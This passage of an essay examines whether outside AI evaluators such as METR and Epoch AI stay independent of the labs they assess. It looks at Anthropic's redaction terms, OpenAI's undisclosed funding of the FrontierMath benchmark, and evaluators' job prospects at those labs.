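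Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the science of losing control of AI is too immature for evaluators simply to verify in private that a company is safe. On that view, other researchers need to see the evidence and argue about it. If they can't see it, they also can't tell whether an evaluator reached a mild conclusion because of the evidence or because it wanted to be invited back.

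The terms changed a good deal in 2026:

| METR publication | What METR could see | The company's control over the text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the February report, May | Supporting documents and answers to questions | Veto and redaction | No redactions |
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Internal models and unpublished company information | Approval of unpublished facts, but not of the report | Some supporting details removed |
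| Misalignment review, October | The internal version of the August report | Veto and redaction | No redactions, minor wording changes |
| Acceleration assessment, November | Extensive internal evidence | Redaction, which METR could disclose | Most of the best evidence removed |

METR gained more freedom to publish its conclusions, but the public could check less of the reasoning behind the November assessment. This may be hard to avoid, because an evaluator that sees more confidential information has to leave more out of its public report.

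METR also agreed with Anthropic about the overall level of risk in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and in its two reviews of automated research. These three agreements are weak evidence of softening if the risk really was low. Suppose that, when risk is low, an impartial evaluator would agree 90% of the time and one anxious to please would agree 99% of the time. The chance of three agreements in a row would be 73% for the impartial evaluator and 97% for the anxious one, so the agreements barely help to tell them apart. METR's behaviour will be more revealing when it thinks a model is too dangerous and the company disagrees.

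### OpenAI's money and the FrontierMath benchmark

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, handled a different kind of dependence, on OpenAI's funding, less well. In November 2024 it released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI systems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the questions and owned them. OpenAI could see the problems and solutions for all but 50, which Epoch held back for independent testing. Epoch said that good benchmarks are expensive to build and that it had approached several possible funders before partnering with OpenAI.

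The public did not learn of OpenAI's role until around 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, compared with a previous best of 2.0%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, more than 60 mathematicians who helped write the problems still did not know about OpenAI's involvement after the announcement. The post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* said most contributors had believed that the questions and answers would stay private and that only Epoch would run the test. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch admitted the organisation had made mistakes.

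The Decoder reported that a non-disclosure agreement with OpenAI had delayed the disclosure. Epoch therefore withheld a fact that people needed to judge a lab's result, but fear of losing access or a job needn't have played any part. There is also no sign that Epoch flattered o3. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought OpenAI had reported the score accurately, but said publicly that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on the held-back questions it was still preparing.

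Epoch and METR both accepted confidentiality, but METR's November agreement let it reveal that Anthropic had removed evidence. Epoch's agreement barred it for a time from disclosing even that the funding existed. An evaluator can avoid Epoch's mistake by refusing to sign anything that stops it from disclosing who paid for the work and who can see the results. Refusing is easier for an evaluator with other funding. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists a $22.7m grant from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, though the grant leaves Epoch exposed to any pressure from its largest funder.

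### How much research needs private access

Many researchers have no special access to lose. Greenblatt's criticism of Anthropic's security rules and Stein-Perlman's attack on the labs' test reports relied on published documents. Anyone can test a released model as a paying customer, and researchers can study the inner workings of open models on their own computers.

Some people who have worked with labs also think outsiders overrate private access. A year after moving from Redwood to Anthropic, Roger wrote that he agreed with Greenblatt about this, at least for the research that most excited him. He had also overestimated how much easier a lab would make experiments that a well-funded nonprofit could run. His agreement depended on open models staying fairly close to the frontier. He thought private access would have mattered more if the only models good at reasoning had been closed and their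 owners had hidden the reasoning.

Internal data is harder to replace. Anthropic could show Roger how hundreds of employees used coding agents and what happened during the training of its main models. Outsiders can't get that information with a paid subscription, and METR's work on acceleration needed similar internal evidence. So dependence on access probably has little effect on research into how models behave in general, but much more on research into what a particular company is doing, which includes much of the scrutiny the public most wants from an independent evaluator.

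### When the evaluator is also a job candidate

Losing model access would hurt METR as an organisation, so leaders who worry about it might cut harsh sentences that their staff have written. A researcher worried about their own chances of a lab job might never write those sentences. Comparing drafts would therefore reveal the leaders' caution but not the researcher's.

Evaluators sometimes face both pressures at once, depending on a lab for model access while also having the prospect of a job there. Bak-Coleman (2026) pointed out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that one of the people who worked on METR's assessment of acceleration was in talks with Anthropic about a job. This is the clearest known case of an independent evaluator with a real prospect of a job at the lab being assessed, and it is public because METR disclosed it. No public evidence indicates that the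 evaluator softened any findings, and several other people worked on the assessment.

METR had used a checklist from AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations. One question on it is whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the company or a direct competitor, and METR correctly answered no. Bak-Coleman objects that this misses pending job offers and recent employment, while the scientific journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. The standard also can't stop a lab from using future access as leverage. An evaluator could easily address pending job offers by asking staff to report job talks and taking them off work on that company until the talks end.

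Working inside a lab could combine evaluators' dependence on access with hopes of employment there. Bak-Coleman's earlier article, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), compared embedded evaluators to the resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. METR's team now works among people who could become its colleagues. METR had already disclosed, in a passage Gyges quotes, that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees. Gyges argues that rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR from assessing Anthropic.

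Greenblatt's career may offer a way to study the effect of access separately from that of job hopes. He is one of Anthropic's sharpest technical critics, and METR, which depends on the company's cooperation, now lists him among its technical staff. Researchers could compare how his published criticism of Anthropic changed after he joined METR with how his criticism of labs that give METR less access changed. If his criticism became milder only towards Anthropic, access would be a more likely reason than a general wish to work at a lab, though something he learned in the job might also have changed his mind.
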